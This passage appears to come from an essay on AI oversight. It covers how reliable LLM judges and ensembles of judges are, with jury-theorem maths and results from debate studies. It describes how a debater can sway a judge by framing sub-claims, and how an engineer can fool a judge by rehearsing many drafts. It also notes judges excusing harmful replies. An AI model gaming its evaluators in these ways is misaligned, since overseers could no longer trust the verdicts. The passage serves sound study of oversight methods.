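Such a change isn't always a mistake. Liao and colleagues describe a conversation in which somebody who felt "a bit buzzed" asked whether to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. The AI system said yes, immediately. When GPT-OSS-120B saw only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, it judged that the reply broke it. When it saw all 57 rules, it judged that the reply encouraged safety. Lawyers often read one provision of a statute in light of the others, and a rule about preventing imminent harm might reasonably affect how a judge reads the rule about illegal behaviour. However, the same leniency also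 weakened rules that OpenAI treats as most important. For example, another judge excused a reply that told someone their family would be better off if they died.

If LLM judges treat sub-claims as they treat these rules, a debater can gain an advantage without lying by choosing how to present them. He can surround a weak sub-claim with many others to get the judge to overlook it, or ask her to consider his opponent's sub-claim alone to get her to reject it. It would also be unclear which verdict the debate was supposed to reproduce.

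Liao and colleagues tried several remedies. Making the judge go through the rules one at a time within a single answer reduced the conflicts for three judges but increased them for two. Rewriting the rules worked better. An AI system removed ambiguities, partly by adding rules about which others take priority. The two best revisions removed the conflict from 18 and 21 per cent of conversations, while creating a new one in 4 per cent.

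They also trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to make its verdict on the whole set agree with its separate verdicts, which cut the rate of conflict from 71 to 38 per cent. They note that they could equally well have trained the separate verdicts to agree with the verdict on the whole set. This training makes a judge more consistent, but it can't show which verdict was right.

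## Ensembles of judges: when more opinions help

If one judge is often wrong, it seems sensible to ask several and follow the majority. An ensemble is a group of judges whose separate verdicts someone combines into one. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. His jury theorem assumes that:

1. The question has two possible answers, one of them correct.
2. Every judge has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above 50 per cent.
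3. The judges err independently, so learning that one of them is wrong tells you nothing about the others.

Under these assumptions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. (Odd numbers avoid ties.)

Five judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time do as well as the earlier group of five that followed its majority. The chance that at least three are right is

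10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three or four judges out of five. With 101 such judges, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time. But if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 32 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 only 2 per cent. An ensemble amplifies whatever tendency its members already have.

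As with a single judge, the verdict doesn't show which kind of ensemble produced it, because a vote of about 61 to 40 is typical of both kinds when there are 101 judges.

### Misleading evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's competence and independence conditions are hard to satisfy together. For example, the council's members all read the same inspection report, so if it is misleading, many of them will make the same mistake, and their errors aren't independent. We can restore independence by considering the cases with misleading reports separately, since each member may still judge rightly or wrongly on her own. But in those cases most members are probably wrong, so they aren't competent.

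The table compares two councils whose members vote independently once they have the evidence. In council A, 75 per cent of reports are sound and the rest mislead. Each member votes correctly 80 per cent of the time when the report is sound and 20 per cent of the time when it misleads. In council B, 80 per cent of reports are sound, and each member votes correctly 90 per cent of the time when the report is sound and 30 per cent of the time when it misleads.

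| Members | Council A is right | Council B is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 70% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 72% | 82.6% |
| 9 | 74% | 81.9% |
| 101 | 75% | 80.0% |

Council A becomes more accurate as it grows but never passes 75 per cent, because a large majority is almost always wrong when the report is misleading. This fits Dietrich and Spiekermann's view that it is sound to conclude that larger groups are more reliable, but that the infallibility of huge groups follows only from premises that nobody has justified.

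Council B does best with five members. Adding more barely improves its accuracy on sound reports and makes it less likely to reach a correct majority by luck on misleading ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that some later theorems also support a limited and possibly small group.

### How many judges are nine judges?

Statisticians measure shared mistakes with the error correlation ρ. It is 0 when judges err independently and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time and ρ is 0.68, a second judge is wrong in 81 per cent of the cases where the first is wrong, compared with 40 per cent if their errors were independent.

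Let ε be each judge's chance of making a mistake. *SLMJury*, the June 2026 comparison of small LLM judges, gives the variance of the error in a vote of K judges as

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

For independent judges, the part in square brackets is 1. So K correlated judges reduce random error only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective number of judges:

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

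| Error correlation ρ | Nine judges count as | Any number of judges count as at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.68 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

At a correlation of 0.95, eight extra judges are worth a twentieth of one judge.

These high values are realistic for LLMs. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang formed juries by asking one model the same question several times. On 419 pairs of answers chosen to trip up judges, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax models.

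The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3 per cent of the time alone, 47.5 per cent in a jury of three and 48.2 per cent in a jury of five. The gain from one judge to five was about eight questions. Five independent judges of the same accuracy would have done worse than one, at about 43 per cent, because each was wrong more often than right. Correlation between judges' errors limits how much a jury can amplify their weaknesses, as well as their strengths.

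To predict how well a jury would do, Yang and colleagues let the chance q that a juror is right vary from question to question, much as it varied between sound and misleading reports. They drew q from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with parameters

α = ps, β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

and p is the accuracy of a single judge. For three judges with p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.68, this predicts that the majority is right 60.3 per cent of the time. The jury theorem predicts 64.8. On the 419 pairs, the typical error in predicting a jury's accuracy was 7.8 percentage points if the researchers assumed independence and 0.8 if they used the measured correlation.

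Yang and colleagues also tested juries that mixed model families, and these still did worse than independent judges would have. They conclude that mixing families isn't enough to make errors independent when every judge works from the same instructions. Mixing may still help. If it lowered the correlation between judges' errors from 0.95 to 0.3, the jury would still fall short of independence, but nine judges would count as 2.6 independent ones instead of 1.05.

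*SLMJury* found almost no benefit from voting among good judges. It tested all ten possible juries of three drawn from the five most accurate of 16 small models. The best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time, against 89.55 per cent for the best single judge. The 0.06-point difference is half the standard error, so it could easily be chance. The worst jury scored 88.82 per cent, less than the best judge alone, despite running three models instead of one.

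These judges could see the reference answer, so they mainly had to decide whether two answers matched. Judging without a reference answer is harder, and judges might then make more varied mistakes, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains from combining judges in that setting.

### People who vote after a debate

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested ensembles of people and of LLMs on debates about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, exoplanets and images of black holes. Each topic had ten pairs of statements, and each pair had one true statement and one false one. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, taking three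 turns of up to 100 words.

The 507 human participants first said what they believed about the topic in general, such as whether anyone had built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate or questioning a single adviser, they chose and rated again. Some also discussed the question with other people or with LLMs.

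After a debate, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Nineteen of them switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a single adviser, average confidence rose from 57 to 73, but accuracy fell from 51 to 49 per cent. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. They were right 58 per cent of the time, which wasn't reliably better than guessing.

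Carro and colleagues later sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and used the answers each member gave before any discussion to calculate how the group would have voted. One version counted every vote equally, and the other gave more weight to more confident people. The first row below is the average for all 324 people in the three experiments that supplied the groups, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows.

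| | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both kinds of vote improved by 19 points, which was statistically significant, while individuals improved by about 10. The jury theorem suggests that the votes improved more because the debate raised individual accuracy from slightly below half to above half. Voting therefore increased accuracy after the debate, whereas it had reduced it before.

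The advantage of the weighted vote over the plain majority is much less certain. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 47 groups and the majority in 45.

In half of the groups, most members had a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate increased the share of these groups in which the weighted vote was right from 19 to 44 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. After debate, the vote was right in 86 per cent of the other groups.

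Talking to each other didn't make people more accurate. After the debate, 127 of them met in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everybody to take part. Eighty had the right answer before the discussion and 79 after it, though their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among 105 people who each joined a discussion with two LLMs, the number with the right answer rose from 57 to 60, which may be due to chance.

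### Panels of models

Most of the LLM judges did not improve after a debate. Of five leading commercial models with no belief planted in them, only GPT-5.2 became clearly more accurate. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Gemma strongly favoured whichever argument came first, as did Llama-3.1-8B, which was right 83 per cent of the time when the true side came first and 42 per cent when it came second. A jury of copies of one model would share this bias, but showing half of them the arguments in the opposite order would reveal it.

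Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and used instructions to give each copy a general belief, right for some and wrong for others. The majority held the right belief in half of the panels and the wrong one in the rest, and it always outnumbered the minority by one judge.

After a debate, the majority vote of three judges was right 53.8 per cent of the time, up from 50.5, but the gain wasn't significant. Seven judges were not reliably more accurate than three. But an average near 50 per cent was largely built into the design, which planted right or wrong beliefs in the judges. Panels of three voted correctly 95 per cent of the time when most members had received the right belief and 12 per cent of the time when most had received the wrong one. The experiment shows that a vote preserves a belief most judges share, but not how accurate an LLM jury would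 be without planted beliefs.

When the judges in a panel discussed the debate, those in the minority sometimes gave way, and those who were right did so more often than those who were wrong. In uniform panels of three, 25.8 per cent of minority judges with the right belief abandoned the correct answer, while 17.7 per cent of those with the wrong belief adopted it. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent. The judges who were right gave way more often even though they had been slightly more confident. However, the difference in panels of three was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

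The pattern reversed when the panels mixed five different models and gave each judge a different demographic identity. In diverse panels of seven, only 11.1 per cent of the minority judges who were right gave up the correct answer, and 27.8 per cent of those who were wrong switched to it. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58 to 64 per cent, but lowered that of uniform panels of seven from 51 to 48 per cent. Because the judges differed in both model and assigned identity, the study can't show which difference mattered.

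Requiring panels to agree made them less accurate. Accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent for uniform panels of three, and from 93 to 82 per cent for those whose majority had started with the right belief. The scoring may explain part of this fall, because the researchers counted as wrong the 4 per cent of panels that never agreed.

Other studies have also struggled to show that discussion helps LLM judges. In *SLMJury*, groups of three judges criticised each other's verdicts for up to five rounds, and no group did as well as its best member alone. The paper suggests that judges who report only "correct" or "incorrect" may have little to teach each other, so a confident mistake can spread.

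Yang and colleagues saw large gains when they let a weak judge argue with a strong one. A small Qwen3 model paired with the much better GLM-5.1 reached 89.7 per cent, up 24 points from the first round. But GLM-5.1 had scored 90.0 per cent without any help, so asking it alone would have worked as well. They also warn that their program counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened, so they don't credit the gains to discussion.

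### Finding a minority that is right

When most judges are wrong, the ensemble needs some reason to follow the others. If it knows how accurate each judge is, it can give better judges more weight. As *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is

log(p / (1 − p))

as long as the judges' errors are independent. A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. If one of the better judges sits with two of the weaker ones and all three votes count equally, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time. With the weights, the better judge always prevails and the group is right 90 per cent of the time.

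It takes six of the weaker judges to outvote the stronger one. If the six are copies of one model, they will outvote her every time they disagree with her, even though they provide no more information than one copy. To avoid this, the same paper also tries a method that doesn't assume independence. The method uses past questions with known answers to record which answer was correct for each pattern of votes. With 13 judges there are 8,192 patterns. But a judge with no ground truth doesn't have these records or know anyone's accuracy.

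The Dawid–Skene method (1979) estimates each judge's accuracy from the votes alone. It estimates the answers to many questions, scores each judge against those answers, uses the scores to improve the estimates, and repeats. This can identify a careless judge. But if most judges share a mistake, the method will treat their answers as correct and give less weight to the few who disagree.

Confidence is another substitute for known accuracy. It worked reasonably well for the people in the study by Carro and colleagues, where those who rated their confidence at 75 or more after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all participants. It worked badly for LLMs with a planted belief, because those given the wrong belief were less confident when they chose the right answer than when they chose the wrong one.

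Weighting by confidence still helped when the LLM majority was wrong, but it hurt when the majority was right, because it gave confident minorities more influence whether or not they were right. In panels of seven, it raised accuracy from 21 to 43 per cent where most judges had received the wrong belief, and lowered it from 92 to 81 per cent where most had received the right one.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking people to vote and to predict how the group will vote. Their rule is to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted. The rule needs no answer key or record of past votes.

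Suppose you ask a crowd whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 65 per cent say "yes" because Philadelphia is large and famous. People who know the right answer also know that many others don't, so they predict a large vote for "yes". People who believe it is Philadelphia expect most others to agree with them. If the average prediction is that 75 per cent will say "yes", then "no" is more popular than people expected, so the rule chooses "no".

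It works because the size of a majority can be informative even when its direction isn't. Suppose everyone knows that 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65 per cent would say yes if it weren't. Yes wins in either case, so you can't learn the answer from which side wins. But nobody is certain which case is true, so people's predictions of the yes vote average somewhere between 65 and 90 per cent. The actual yes vote will be above that average if Philadelphia is the capital and below it if it isn't, so in both cases the right answer gets more votes than people predicted.

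Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of works of art. According to MIT News, it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a simple majority and 24.2 per cent fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. If the majority got 30 questions in 100 wrong, a 21.3 per cent reduction would leave about 24 errors.

The rule depends on a minority that knows something and also knows that others don't. If nobody knows the answer, any gap between the vote and the prediction is noise. The rule can also fail when a minority is wrong but expects everyone else to disagree. If 3 per cent of a crowd say the Earth is flat and the average prediction is that 1 per cent will, "flat" is surprisingly popular and the rule chooses it. People who care about the outcome could also cheat by predicting that hardly anyone will vote for the answer they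 want.

The rule may suit LLMs less well than people. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tested it on ensembles of LLMs and argues that, in theory, it is weaker there than an ordinary majority vote. The paper's own methods beat both in every ensemble. One likely difficulty is that a copy of a model rarely has information the other copies lack.

### Voting, discussion and diversity

These three remedies deal with different mistakes. Suppose a council member misreads a number in the inspection report. A vote will correct her mistake if most of the others read the number correctly, even if nobody finds out what went wrong.

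Suppose only one member saw the river in flood in January. A vote would overrule her. Discussion can help, because she can tell the others what she saw and send the clerk to check the mill's records. This is how a single correct member won over the groups that worked on the Linda puzzle. But if she has only a vague sense that the bridge is unsafe, she has nothing to show them and may give in to the majority. Discussion also makes the members' later votes less independent, so they count for less, like the opinions of experts who have copied one another. The council should therefore record everyone's opinion before the discussion starts.

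If all the members trust the same faulty formula for metal fatigue, a vote will confirm the mistake and a discussion will probably make them more confident in it. They need a member who uses a different method. She may be outvoted, so diversity works best when there are enough such members to change the majority, or when they can show the others what is wrong. It achieves nothing if the different method leads to the same mistake, or if the inspector left the crucial measurement out of the report they all rely on.

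Diversity also makes a jury harder to hack, which is why Voudouris recommends juries for debate. The engineer in the earlier example fools a single judge 87 per cent of the time by rehearsing 100 drafts, each with a 2 per cent chance of working. Against three judges with unrelated weaknesses, each draft has to fool at least two, and the chance of that is only 0.12 per cent. She then succeeds 11 per cent of the time with 100 drafts, but 69 per cent of the time with 1,000. If the three judges share their weaknesses, 100 drafts are again enough to succeed 87 per cent of the time.

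None of these studies tested a jury against debaters who could search for arguments that would fool that particular panel. The debaters used by Carro and colleagues defended statements the researchers had assigned and had no chance to search for such arguments. The researchers also didn't test voting in diverse panels, though the jury theorem favours independent votes from judges with different weaknesses.
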